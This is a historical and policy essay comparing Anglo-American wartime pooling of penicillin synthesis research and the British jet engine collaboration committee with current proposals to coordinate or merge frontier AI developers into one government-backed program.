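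*Medical Research*, the British official history (Green and Covell, 1953), calls the result "a unique Anglo-American co-operative effort". More than a thousand chemists took part, according to *John Clark Sheehan* (Corey and Roberts). The official scientific account, *Chemistry of Penicillin* (Clarke, 1949), covers work from 23 academic, medical and other laboratories.

The UK Government's *Exchange of Information relating to the Synthesis of Penicillin* (1946) reprints the American model contract, which took effect on 15 December 1943. A company first had to report everything it already knew about purifying penicillin and about its chemical structure, including anything it had learned through agreements with other companies. After that it reported on the 15th of each month, and sooner if it found something new. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) could inspect the company's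 work and records. OSRD passed the information to the other contractors and to the British, who sent back their own reports at least once a month.

This was a better channel than the one Rubber Reserve had given the butadiene companies, because penicillin chemists received other groups' results without asking, while the butadiene companies had to know what to ask Edward Weidlein for. Written reports are also more useful for chemical research than for running a fermentation tank, because a good chemist can often repeat a reaction from a description of the materials and conditions. OSRD filtered some of what it sent, though. Sampat writes that it distilled the companies' reports and passed on general information about processes in a way that protected their proprietary positions.

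Everyone who received the reports had to keep them secret. The contract barred a company from telling anyone outside the project about the work and required it to get written consent before letting a foreign citizen take part. Neither government could send the reports to anyone who had not accepted comparable patent terms.

### Who would own a shared discovery

The contract divided inventions by whether the inventor had used information from the pool. If a company made an invention without such information, it kept the patent. The company had to give the government a free licence for defense, as under OSRD's long form, but OSRD could also require it to license anyone OSRD named. The royalty could not exceed 5 percent of the licensee's lowest net wholesale price for penicillin. These duties also covered relevant inventions the company had made before signing.

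If an invention owed anything to information from the pool, Bush decided whether to apply for a patent and who would own it. He could divide the rights between the inventor and the people whose information had helped, and his decision was final. The government's free licence and the 5 percent limit applied here too.

This second rule would probably have covered most of the valuable inventions. After a few months of reading one another's reports, chemists at any company would have found it hard to prove that an idea had not drawn on those reports. United States Rubber's men had made a similar point about the tire makers' compounding pool. In practice each company relied on Bush to be fair. He told the companies that he did not intend any "inequitable treatment" and would balance reasonable profits against reasonable prices.

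The rule gave companies a reason to report promptly, because dated reports were evidence of what they had contributed. But it could also have tempted a company close to a solution to hold back a result until it could claim the whole invention. The monthly deadline and the right of inspection made this harder, though not impossible.

The contract's royalty limit did not clearly prevent several companies' royalties from adding up. A synthesis takes many steps, and different companies might have patented them. If four companies each owned a necessary step and each charged 5 percent, a licensee would have paid 20 percent. The later agreement between the governments applied the limit to the "total royalty rate" when one country asked the other's companies for licences.

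Companies had helped shape these terms. Swann found that the patent clauses closely resembled proposals that Lilly, Winthrop, and a group of executives from Merck, Pfizer and Squibb had sent to Richards that October. Merck, Pfizer and Squibb also appear to have had their own version of the contract, since the Wellcome Collection's *Anglo-American Agreement* lists a separate form for the other contractors. The differences were probably small, because Swann read the Squibb contract and considered the rest very similar.

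Companies joined the synthesis program by signing contracts they had partly proposed, so *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* (Barber, 2024) goes too far, for this program, in describing American wartime policy on penicillin patents as compulsory licensing in effect. Sampat suggests that OSRD's short-form patent clause may have discouraged Merck, Pfizer and Squibb from taking contracts for their fermentation research. OSRD waived that clause for the synthesis program, and all three signed. The change in terms probably helped, though they may also have signed because they were more afraid of missing out on a synthesis than of sharing one.

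It is unclear how much the government paid the companies. The published form has no payment clause, but Sampat says the medical committee funded them.

The two governments took much longer to settle terms with each other. They concluded their agreement on 25 January 1946 and made it retroactive to 1 December 1943. The 23-month exchange had already ended on 31 October 1945, and the chemists had evidently been willing to share results while diplomats were still negotiating.

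Under the agreement, the American government would judge what each participant, American or British, had contributed to inventions with American patents. The British government would do the same for British patents, and the two governments would decide jointly on patents elsewhere. Each government had to consult the other before dividing the rights. They also agreed that participants should not use patents in other countries to block one another's exports.

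According to Garrison, the two governments and Merck were to receive free licences to all relevant patents for all purposes. Companies that officials judged to have contributed less would get free licences only to publicly owned patents, and for narrower uses. This ranking must have come from separate decisions, since the printed agreement names no company. The ranking would have given Merck a considerable advantage over the competitors with which it had shared its research.

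### Settling the structure

Chemists usually worked out an unknown structure by breaking the molecule into pieces, identifying them and deducing how they had fitted together. In 1943 the Oxford group described one piece of penicillin, penicillamine. Their test indicated that it contained sulfur, but they left sulfur out of their formulas. Swann thinks they may have trusted earlier published reports that penicillin had none. Squibb's chemists had also rejected sulfur. The mistake had been corrected by that December, when the American contract defined penicillin as a compound containing sulfur.

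British and American chemists were also studying slightly different substances. Their molds made penicillins with the same core but different groups of atoms, called side chains, attached to it. Laboratories working in secret might have taken much longer to find out why their results did not match.

Late in 1943 Abraham and Chain proposed that penicillin's core contained a beta-lactam, a ring of three carbon atoms and one nitrogen. Such a small ring is strained and breaks open easily. Merck's chemists could not confirm the structure. The main rival formula contained an oxazolone, a five-membered ring that was more familiar to chemists and seemed easier to make.

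On 31 January 1944, less than seven weeks after the contracts took effect, Merck reported that it had combined an oxazolone with penicillamine and obtained an antibacterial product. Oxford reported a similar result with a slightly different oxazolone on 27 March. Both groups had made a trace of penicillin, but no one could turn the reaction into a practical process. Vincent du Vigneaud's group at Cornell eventually isolated the synthetic penicillin and published the result in 1946.

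The reaction probably made the rival formula look more promising than it was, because its ingredients were the pieces that formula suggested. Chemists settled the dispute with X-rays. Dorothy Hodgkin at Oxford passed them through penicillin crystals and calculated the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. According to Short, this work had confirmed the beta-lactam ring by January 1945.

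Knowing the structure did not lead to a practical synthesis. The American government had withdrawn its support by December 1945, when companies were already producing plenty of penicillin from mold. It later spent $30,000 preparing the 1,094-page official account, which published the results of the secret reports. Corey and Roberts call the wartime record an "ominous summary" of failed attempts.

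### Sheehan's synthesis and the reasons for failure

John Sheehan had worked on purifying penicillin at Merck during the war. He moved to MIT in 1946 and began trying to synthesize the drug in 1948, when no other leading chemist saw much point in trying. He compared the task to "placing an anvil on top of a house of cards", because the reactions needed to finish the molecule tended to destroy it. In 1957 he and Kenneth Henery-Logan completed the first full synthesis of a natural penicillin, penicillin V. They closed the molecule's fragile ring with a carbodiimide, a mild reagent that Sheehan's group had introduced two years earlier for joining amino acids.

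Sheehan's success suggests that the wartime chemists failed mainly because the problem was hard. He knew the correct structure from the start and still needed nine years, partly because he had to develop gentler reactions first. But the problem was probably less hard than the twelve years between the X-ray result and his synthesis suggest, because hardly anyone else was trying after 1945. A thousand chemists might have found a suitable reagent sooner than one university group.

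Lack of time mattered less. The laboratories had only about ten months between the confirmation of the structure and the end of the exchange, which was very short for such a problem. But another year or two would probably not have been enough, and the wartime need for synthetic penicillin was disappearing as fermentation improved.

Too many groups may also have worked on the same approaches. Merck and Oxford tried nearly the same reaction within two months, and several groups devised their own ways of making penicillamine after Oxford had made it. Regular reports could have encouraged everyone to pursue the latest promising result. But chemists need to repeat one another's experiments to check them, and the mistake about sulfur came from published papers, before the formal exchange began. Oxford and Merck also kept disagreeing about the structure while reading each other's reports. The pool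 left each laboratory free to follow its own ideas, which a single director might not have done.

There was no separate race to compare with the program, so we can't say whether competing companies would have done better. They might have tried more varied reactions, or they might have kept useful evidence about the structure to themselves. Sheehan's work doesn't provide that comparison, because he started with the structure the wartime groups had established. Swann concluded that the program had "paved the way" for the syntheses of the 1950s. If so, sharing probably helped chemists understand penicillin, though it didn't give them a way to manufacture it.

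The program also did not test whether its patent terms would have worked. Before any of the companies had a process worth owning, they agreed to let Bush divide the rights, and he never had to choose between them. Sheehan's patents show how difficult that choice might have been. His synthesis included 6-aminopenicillanic acid, which manufacturers could produce in quantity by fermentation and use as the starting point for new penicillins that killed resistant bacteria. After a long legal fight over the patents, MIT received almost $30 million in royalties.

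## British jet engines: a committee of rivals and a nationalized pioneer

British engine makers began pooling their jet engine research in 1941 without first agreeing who would own the results. The Ministry of Aircraft Production, which directed the wartime aircraft industry, set up a committee in which competing companies exchanged designs and test data. Each company kept building its own engine. Power Jets, the small firm Frank Whittle had founded to develop his invention, was state-owned by the end of the war, while the large companies stayed private.

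A jet engine compresses air and burns fuel in it. The hot gas turns a turbine, which drives the compressor, then rushes out of the back and pushes the aircraft forward. Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on such an engine in January 1930. The Air Ministry did not keep it secret, and the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* records that German trade officials bought copies of the published patent and passed them to manufacturers and research institutes. The idea was public, but engineers still had to find alloys that could survive in the turbine, keep a flame steady in fast-moving air, and stop the spinning parts from breaking up.

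*The contributions of Power Jets Ltd to jet propulsion* (Feilden, 2016) traces two lines of British work, one to Whittle and the other to A. A. Griffith of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government laboratory at Farnborough. Whittle compressed the air with an impeller, a single disc that flings it outwards. Farnborough preferred an axial compressor, which drives the air along a shaft through rows of small blades. From 1937 its industrial partner was Metropolitan-Vickers, a Manchester maker of heavy electrical equipment. None of the company's aircraft engines reached production. *Metropolitan Vickers, the Gas Turbine, and the State* (2013) describes them as technically advanced but slow to develop, because the company had no organization for turning a design into a product.

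### Power Jets and Rover

A small investment bank, O. T. Falk, helped set up Power Jets in 1936, and the state was involved from the beginning. Whittle (1945) explained that some of his shares were in trust for the Air Ministry, which also let him work for the company on his officer's pay. From July 1939 the government met all the company's costs. Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, calls Power Jets "almost a surrogate official project" and uses ministry files and company papers to argue that officials indulged Whittle for too long. This contradicts the popular story that the government ignored him.

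Power Jets could not manufacture engines in quantity, so in March 1940 officials chose the Rover car company to build the W.2, Power Jets' new engine for the Meteor fighter, and asked for "a very intimate basis of co-operation". The two companies soon argued about commercial rights after the war. Power Jets thought Rover should be content with the profit on its production contract. But Feilden, who had worked for Whittle, later told Nahum that the W.2 design was not mechanically complete when Rover received it. Rover's engineers had to solve problems that Power Jets had not yet solved, and they naturally came to regard some of the engine as their own.

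They also thought they could improve its layout. In Whittle's engine the air reversed direction twice between the compressor and the turbine. This kept the engine short, but it wasted power and required combustion chambers that only the most skilled sheet-metal workers could make. Adrian Lombard of Rover designed a version in which the air flowed straight through. It needed a longer shaft, which he supported with an extra bearing and a coupling.

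Rover built this engine in secret, apparently with encouragement from two senior ministry officials, and did not present it officially until February 1942. Power Jets' patent agent accused the officials of colluding with Rover, and Whittle demanded an inquiry into the judgment of the civil servants in charge. He said his team had been considering the same layout but could not spare time from the existing engine. That May the ministry allowed Rover to continue, provided the work did not delay production of the current version, the W.2B.

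### The Gas Turbine Collaboration Committee

The ministry had meanwhile been bringing in other companies. Early in 1941 Henry Tizard, its leading scientific adviser, asked the aircraft maker de Havilland to design a jet engine. Officials usually relied on competition between engine makers, but the jet's problems were so new that they agreed to a forum where everyone could discuss them. Ernest Hives, the head of Rolls-Royce, supposedly suggested it, remarking that British firms were already giving the Americans so much information that they might as well give it to one another. The ministry's head of research, F. J. Linnell, hoped only to bring "the various factions within speaking distance of each other".

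Harold Roxbee Cox, the government scientist who ran the jet program, became chairman of the Gas Turbine Collaboration Committee. In a memoir quoted in Cranfield University's *Gas Turbine Collaboration Committee*, he recalled a first meeting at a Birmingham hotel in October 1941, but the National Archives' *Ministry of Aircraft Production and successors* dates it to 1 November. He listed the members as Power Jets, Metropolitan-Vickers, de Havilland, Ricardo, Bristol, Armstrong Siddeley and Rolls-Royce. Ministry and Farnborough staff also attended. He did not list Rover, although Nahum writes that the committee involved every company working on the new engine.

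Members shared design work and test data. The committee met at each member's premises in turn, and specialist panels collected technical details of each engine and its performance. Neither Roxbee Cox nor Nahum mentions a contract that obliged a company to disclose everything it knew, of the kind the American penicillin chemists had signed, or an official with the right to inspect company records. But most of the companies worked under government contracts, so the ministry probably had other ways to press a reluctant member.

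Roxbee Cox recalled that the companies all had ideas but hesitated to share them with Whittle or each other. He told them that they could safely disclose obvious extensions of the technology once they had patented them, and that the whole field would advance faster if they did. According to Nahum, the committee "banished" patents from its agenda, assuming that someone would settle after the war what companies owed for using a rival's patent. An early patent application at least recorded who had thought of something first. British engineers could use a rival's idea at once, without knowing what it would eventually cost, whereas the American butadiene producers had agreed on a royalty ceiling in advance.

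This arrangement suited companies with large engineering staffs, which could quickly use what they heard. Roxbee Cox thought Rolls-Royce gained the most from the committee. Power Jets had less to gain at first, because it was ahead of most of the others and its designs were almost its only asset. Whittle opposed the committee at the start but later changed his mind. In a passage from his memoir on Cranfield University's website, he credited the committee with much of Britain's technical lead and praised Roxbee Cox for skating over "a good deal of thin ice".

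The members did not share everything. Rover's straight-through engine was probably well advanced by mid-February 1942, so the company must have been working on it in secret during the committee's first months. Rover hid this design, the most valuable new one in the program, from the firm most likely to object. It seems to have feared being stopped more than being copied, because its managers believed that part of the ministry favored Power Jets and would make them drop the design.

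### What engineers learned from one another

Some of the most useful exchanges took place before the committee existed. Whittle's early engines burned fuel unsteadily until Isaac Lubbock, of Shell's combustion laboratory in Fulham, developed a combustion chamber that solved the problem. Lubbock patented it for Shell, and Whittle fell out with him. Lubbock had done what Roxbee Cox later recommended, but a company could still resent paying, or expecting to pay, for an improvement to its own engine.

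Engineers also had to find someone who could make the parts. The University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of a meeting at Rugby on 18 February 1941* (1941) records that William Hawthorne of Power Jets and an oil-company engineer showed a complete fuel injector and a sectional drawing of it to British Thomson-Houston, the turbine company that had built Whittle's first engine. Its staff concluded that their turbine factory could not make the injector accurately enough, and that the people in their tool room would not want the job either. Power Jets had to rely on other suppliers.

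Impellers caused a more dangerous problem, because those in the enlarged W.2 tended to burst at full speed, and the fragments could pass through the engine and wreck the turbine. In October 1941 Britain sent a dismantled Whittle engine, a full set of W.2B drawings and two Power Jets engineers to General Electric in Massachusetts. General Electric already had relevant know-how from years of work on turbo-superchargers, which use exhaust gas to drive a compressor for a piston engine. It soon produced a reliable engine, and for a time it shipped its own impellers to Power Jets, so Britain received a working part in return for its design.

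De Havilland's engine is the clearest evidence that sharing saved time. The ministry gave its designer, Frank Halford, unrestricted access to Power Jets' data, and Farnborough gave him considerable help. In under two years he had an engine that produced 1,700 pounds of thrust. Rover's W.2B engines were at the time restricted to 1,000 pounds and to taxiing trials, so the Meteor first flew with de Havilland engines, on 5 March 1943. Halford was an experienced engine designer and might have succeeded anyway, but he would have had to repeat many of Whittle's experiments.

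The committee's panels dealt with problems that every company faced. For example, a Metropolitan-Vickers report in the Science Museum Group's collection reviews what mechanical and aerodynamic sub-committees said about flutter, a vibration that can break compressor blades. The catalogue does not name their parent committee, but they were probably part of the Gas Turbine Collaboration Committee, which had reorganized its panels into sub-committees. Companies could discuss such failures fairly freely, because a warning about a broken blade could save a rival months of work without revealing much about how the rest of the engine was made.

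### Why the state took Power Jets

In December 1942 the ministry's chief executive, Wilfrid Freeman, proposed that Rolls-Royce take over Power Jets. He could not legally force one private company to sell itself to another, and the two companies could not agree on a price. Whittle seems to have wanted to be chief engineer of a combined operation, but Freeman did not think he could put Rolls-Royce under Whittle's orders. At the start of 1943, Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet factory instead.

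According to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, Whittle wrote to Stafford Cripps, the minister, on 29 April 1943, urging him to nationalize the entire jet industry. Whittle argued that only the Power Jets shareholders had risked private money, about £23,000, while the state had spent some £2 million. He also argued that the companies had exchanged so much information that no one could sort out their patent claims after the war. Cripps nationalized only Whittle's company. Nahum doubts that the letter influenced him much.

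Public funding does not fully explain why the government nationalized Power Jets rather than its rivals. By the end of 1943 the government had paid Power Jets almost £1.3 million, over sixty times the private investment, but Rover had received about £1.5 million. Cripps told Parliament in April 1944 that the other jet companies also worked under government contract "with facilities largely supplied by the Government", as Hansard (1944) records. He wanted a national center for jet research, and Power Jets had a suitable staff and a factory at Whetstone that the state already owned. Many of his officials were also tired of the company's quarrels. Rolls-Royce had its own factories and a long record of supplying the air force, so forcibly taking it over would have been much riskier for war production.

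Power Jets had little room to bargain. Cripps warned that without a quick agreement he would take back the factory and transfer the workers to a new government company, leaving Power Jets with only its patents and other paper assets. The directors told shareholders that he could use the patents for the Crown anyway. According to Grace's Guide, they accepted £135,563 10s. This was about a tenth of what the government had already spent on the company. Outside investors received just over three times what they had put in, and Whittle gave up his own share. Lawyers for one shareholder complained that the directors had sold just as Whittle's work was giving the company "an almost unlimited value".

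At the end of April 1944, Power Jets (Research and Development) Ltd opened under state ownership, with Roxbee Cox as chairman. It absorbed Farnborough's jet researchers, which merged the two public programs but left the manufacturers separate. Hawthorne, who had worked at Farnborough, called the merger "a great tragedy". Cripps had promised that private companies could use the results. The company had over 1,300 employees a year later and estimated the cost of its first year's experiments at £600,000.

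Whittle wanted Power Jets to develop complete engines, build a trial batch of each, and hand the finished design to a manufacturer. Rolls-Royce and de Havilland threatened to stop collaborating if it did. Their obvious commercial objection was that a state-funded competitor would be receiving their research. Nahum adds that both companies had designed successful engines by then and would not have placed themselves under an outside designer. The ministry could not easily override them, because it needed their engines and their cooperation. In July 1946 the ministry turned Power Jets into the National Gas Turbine Establishment, a conventional government laboratory, and sixteen Power Jets engineers resigned.

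### The engines, and who deserved the credit

Rolls-Royce made Whittle's W.2B reliable and called it the Welland, but built only enough for twenty Meteors of the first type and, temporarily, fifteen of the next production version. It then changed to the Derwent, which it based on Rover's straight-through design. About 500 Derwents followed, and they raised the Meteor's speed from 415 to 470 miles an hour. In October 1944, six months after starting the project, the company ran the Nene, then the most powerful jet engine in the world. The Nene gave 5,000 pounds of thrust, more than three times what the W.2B had produced two years earlier.

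British companies built 745 jet engines by the end of the war, compared with almost 6,500 in Germany (Budrass 2018, *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*). Britain's advantage was in design. The economist Robert Schlaifer, who wrote an early history of aircraft engines, attributed much of the British lead at the end of the war to the policy of collaboration. He contrasted it with the United States, where officials deliberately kept Westinghouse's engineers from learning about the Whittle engine at General Electric. But Britain had also started years earlier than the Americans, so its lead was not due to the committee alone.

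The two most important transfers of know-how also did not depend on the committee. De Havilland received Power Jets' data on the ministry's orders before the committee first met. Rolls-Royce acquired the straight-through engine by taking over Rover's factory, and Lombard stayed in charge of the design. The committee probably helped both companies improve their engines afterward, and it may have helped newcomers such as Bristol more.

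Nahum thinks that supporting several rival engines wasted wartime resources, and that the ministry should have transferred development to one competent company sooner. He may be right about the waste, but in 1940 the ministry did concentrate production on one design, and it chose Rover to make it. When work on that engine stalled, Halford's engine was available. A single program under Rolls-Royce might have done better, but officials would have had to choose Rolls-Royce in 1940, and it wasn't obvious until 1943 that it was the right company.

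There is no sign that sharing weakened the manufacturers' wish to invent during the war. The government paid for most of the development, so they risked little of their own money, and each expected to sell its own engines afterwards. Power Jets also hoped to do this but lost the chance. Its managers had looked forward to replacing Rolls-Royce as the country's leading engine maker, which was never very realistic for a company without a production factory.

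The older accounts, beginning with Whittle's own, describe a brilliant outsider whom officials and industry failed to support. The historian Edward Constant offered a more scholarly version in 1980, arguing that the jet came from people outside the established engine industry who understood why propellers would fail at high speed. Giffard (2016), in *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, emphasizes production and the established companies. She gives Rolls-Royce and de Havilland most of the credit for making the jet usable and argues that Power Jets spent too much of its energy on patent disputes.

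Budrass accepts much of her criticism of the Whittle legend but thinks her own evidence partly supports Constant, because it includes many cases in which the ministry and the established companies failed to see how different the jet was or gave piston engines priority. He also suggests that Whittle was obsessed with patents because his firm, Power Jets, had to cooperate with a far more powerful company whose commercial intentions were unclear. Given what happened to Power Jets, the worry was reasonable, even if the continual quarrels lost the firm the officials' support.

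Giffard's argument fits the later stages better than the beginning. Rolls-Royce and de Havilland could make an engine reliable, which Power Jets never managed, but both started from Whittle's experimental results. The Derwent fits neither account well, because its layout came from a car company that was new to designing aircraft engines, and Rolls-Royce had the engineers to finish it. Lombard later became Rolls-Royce's director of engineering.

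## Proposals to bring rival AI developers into one program

Proposals for AI range from looser cooperation than the British jet committee's to a single national project that absorbs or closes all other projects. They concern frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable models. Many proponents expect these companies to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost all intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

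AI developers guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, more closely than anything else they own. A copy of the weights is enough to run the model, but not to learn how to train a better one. A fairly small number of researchers and engineers have that knowledge. Training also takes compute, the work of many thousands of specialized chips. A thief or a partner can copy weights at almost no cost but can't copy chips that way, so the more ambitious plans rely heavily on controlling chips.

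### Sharing warnings and agreeing on pace

Developers already exchange some safety findings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models for unsafe behavior and published the results. Neither had to hand over its weights, because each could send questions to the other's model. Neither arrangement pooled chips or staff or changed who owned the companies. A company can usually share such findings without revealing how it trained its model, so it loses little by cooperating.

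*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies report their own safety tests to governments. Public institutes would run other tests, perhaps with access to the models' weights, and regulators could eventually block the release of a model that had not passed. Because the reports would go to officials, a company would not automatically learn what its rivals had found.

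Under other proposals, rivals would agree on how fast to develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Under Amodei's plan, the companies would keep their model weights, chips, staff and owners. But they would probably want antitrust clearance first, because a court could see an agreement to delay products as a limit on output.

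In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligence would probably destroy humanity if anyone built it soon. They want governments to develop an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI work everywhere, and eventually to use it. Governments would enforce the halt, which could last decades, by monitoring specialized chips. Developers would remain separate companies but could no longer do their most advanced research. This is the most extreme form of coordination on pace, and it doesn't require any company to share secrets with a rival.

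### A partnership that leaves companies their profits

Belfield's most ambitious idea is a partnership in which the American government, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. His main practical reason is cost. In 2024 he estimated that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million and expected that to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The data center would cost roughly ten times as much as the run. He thought few companies could risk such sums, but several governments could share them.

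The partnership would start with a pilot. Governments would commit in advance to buy the next generation of chips, build a data center in the United States and train one model. If that went well, they would repeat the process on a larger scale every year or two and then absorb the remaining private projects. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively for a time. Companies could still legally train their own models, but those outside the partnership could not compete at the frontier. They could train smaller models or build products on the partnership's models.

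Belfield suggests that the partnership could either keep the weights and let users in member countries send requests to the model, or transfer copies to licensed companies and public agencies. Inspectors would have to watch the licensees to stop them from copying the weights again or training dangerous abilities into the model.

He wants companies to profit because he thinks the government needs their "active and willing partnership". Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without full payment would bring lawsuits and political opposition. Many of their employees hold shares whose value depends on future profits from AI. These are good reasons to expect a partnership to attract more effort than a takeover. But he doesn't say how the partners would divide the money, or what a company would earn from a training method that all the others used.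 The rubber and penicillin contracts dealt with those questions in detail, and their terms affected whether companies joined and what they developed.

His preferred comparison is the F-35 fighter program, led by Lockheed Martin, in which allied countries receive work and access partly according to what they contribute. He admits the program is notorious for delays and overspending. He ranks the allied partnership against a purely private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgment, and the plan he ranks least feasible would need large advantages on the other qualities.

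### One project in place of several

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a closer union in "The Project", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that the leading American developers would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge their efforts, and that Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, after AI had frightened officials by, for example, helping amateurs make biological weapons. He admitted that governments often perform badly, but thought private companies would be worse at handling superintelligence.

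*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), describes a more forceful version. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the companies trailing the leader, "OpenBrain". The government has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. Whether OpenBrain also gained its rivals' know-how would depend on how many of their researchers were willing to join.

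Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the clearest definition in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. In her scenario, the United States government centralizes AGI development "into a single project under its direct control". She takes no position on whether it should, and focuses on how to make such a project less dangerous.

The table compares these plans with Belfield's.

| Plan | Weights | Computing power | Staff | Owners |
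|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Held centrally, or copied to licensed and monitored users | Newest chips go to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively | Strict vetting and secure workplaces | Companies stay private and make profits; Washington has the main say |
| Aschenbrenner | Under government protection against foreign spies | One enormous American cluster | A few hundred core researchers at a secure site, with less freedom to leave | Probably a joint venture of developers, cloud companies and the government |
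| *AI 2027*, one ending | The leading company keeps its own | Trailing companies' compute goes to the leader | Trailing companies' AGI projects close | The leader stays a company, under close government oversight |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Under the project's control | The government may monopolize what frontier training needs | Separate teams for different safety methods | Direct government control of the project, possibly without nationalizing companies |

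Researchers disagree about how to make powerful AI follow human intentions, so Hastings-Woodhouse would give each main approach its own team within the single project and merge teams only if one approach looked especially promising. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would decide whether the project could train a new model. This arrangement would reduce the risk that one director chooses the wrong method, but all the teams would still depend on the same leaders for money and chips.

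Aschenbrenner says much less about the terms for companies joining. He compares the likely relationship to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and calls the remaining details "a story for another day". In his account, the companies could sell civilian products privately once the emergency passed. He does not say what a company would own by then, which it would want to know before deciding whether to merge.

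### Why the Manhattan Project is a poor model for a merger

Supporters and critics of these plans usually compare them to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner expects officials to ask whether they need "an AGI Manhattan Project". Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a similar program for AGI. Belfield writes in a footnote that people had often asked him whether an American "Manhattan Project for AI" should include allies.

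The Manhattan Project had no commercial rivals to merge, because there was no atomic industry in 1942. Most of the people who understood the physics worked at universities. The army hired large companies to build and run its plants. Du Pont made plutonium at Hanford for its costs and a fee of one dollar, and Tennessee Eastman separated uranium at Oak Ridge. These companies brought engineering skill from other businesses and had no atomic products to protect from competitors. AI developers who joined a single program, by contrast, would have to give up secrets on which their present income depends.

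The work of America's allies was the nearest thing to a rival program. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but, as Belfield points out, had no part in decisions, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb. A smaller AI developer invited to join a project under a stronger partner's control could conclude that it might also contribute research and staff, have no say in decisions, and later be denied access to what the project produces.

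Aschenbrenner also mentions Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. This is a better example of how a company can later profit from defense work, but it involves one company and its customer rather than rivals. Belfield considers the F-35 and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but thinks CERN is a poor match because its research has little military use. None of Aschenbrenner, Belfield and Hastings-Woodhouse uses synthetic rubber or penicillin as a model. Those programs brought commercial rivals together, but supporters of a merged AI project don't appear to have made the comparison.

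### The case against a single project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024) questioned the idea of a single project in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* Their greatest concern was that it would concentrate power. When several companies have similar systems, each limits what the others can do, and customers can go elsewhere if one company charges too much or withholds its best model. The leaders of a single project would have no comparable competitor. If their system were far ahead of everyone else's, they could use it to seize political power, and people outside the project might not find out in time to stop them.

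Aschenbrenner uses the same fear to argue for a government project. He thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he trusts courts, Congress and the military's traditions more than a company's board. But he compares the government with a single unchecked executive, while Hadshar and Davidson asked whether several companies that could check one another were safer than one project. The answer depends partly on whether the companies would stay roughly equal. If one was about to pull far ahead anyway, keeping the others open would provide much less protection.

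Belfield accepts that his partnership would concentrate power by reducing perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one. He also expects more bureaucracy and less variety, because a single project might impose one way of training models on everybody. But he argues that rising costs are already reducing the number of developers. That is a fair point about new companies, but it doesn't show that the existing ones have stopped learning from competition.

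It is harder to judge whether the risk of theft justifies a single program. Aschenbrenner thinks the risk is almost enough to justify a government project, because he believes China could steal private companies' weights and training methods. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND and reports that in 2024 no company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Defending against a determined state requires level four or five. Companies would probably need government help to reach those levels, but the government could help several companies without merging them.

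A merger could even make theft easier in some ways, because a spy could find every company's best methods in one place and would have more colleagues to learn them from. The Manhattan Project had strict security, yet the Soviet Union recruited several people with access to its secrets, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Hadshar and Davidson also thought a conspicuous national project might provoke China to try harder. But a single organization would have fewer buildings and computer systems to defend, and it is unclear whether that would outweigh the added risks.

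Strict security would also slow the work. Belfield describes windowless rooms, bans on personal phones and laptops, and intrusive checks on employees' finances and private lives. Some researchers would be ineligible because of their citizenship, and others would refuse to take part. If they left, the project would lose the know-how it had brought the companies together to share.

Barnett and Scher object more to the purpose of an American national project than to its organization. They think it would limit misuse and make safeguards easier to impose, but they rate its risks of loss of control of AI, war and permanent authoritarian rule as high. They also rate the risks of loss of control and misuse as high under private competition. In their view, merging the companies would change who runs a dangerous race but would not end it. A reader who thinks they overestimate the danger would give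 more weight to the arguments about competition and theft.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, an existing U.S. law, could support some of these plans. Under the law, the president can make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, and can use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The law also provides for voluntary agreements with industry, which are the closest modern equivalent of the clearance that Congress created in 1942.

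To start a voluntary agreement, the president or an official acting for him must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. Companies can then meet under government supervision and work out what each will do. Before the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission then monitor the agreement, which lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

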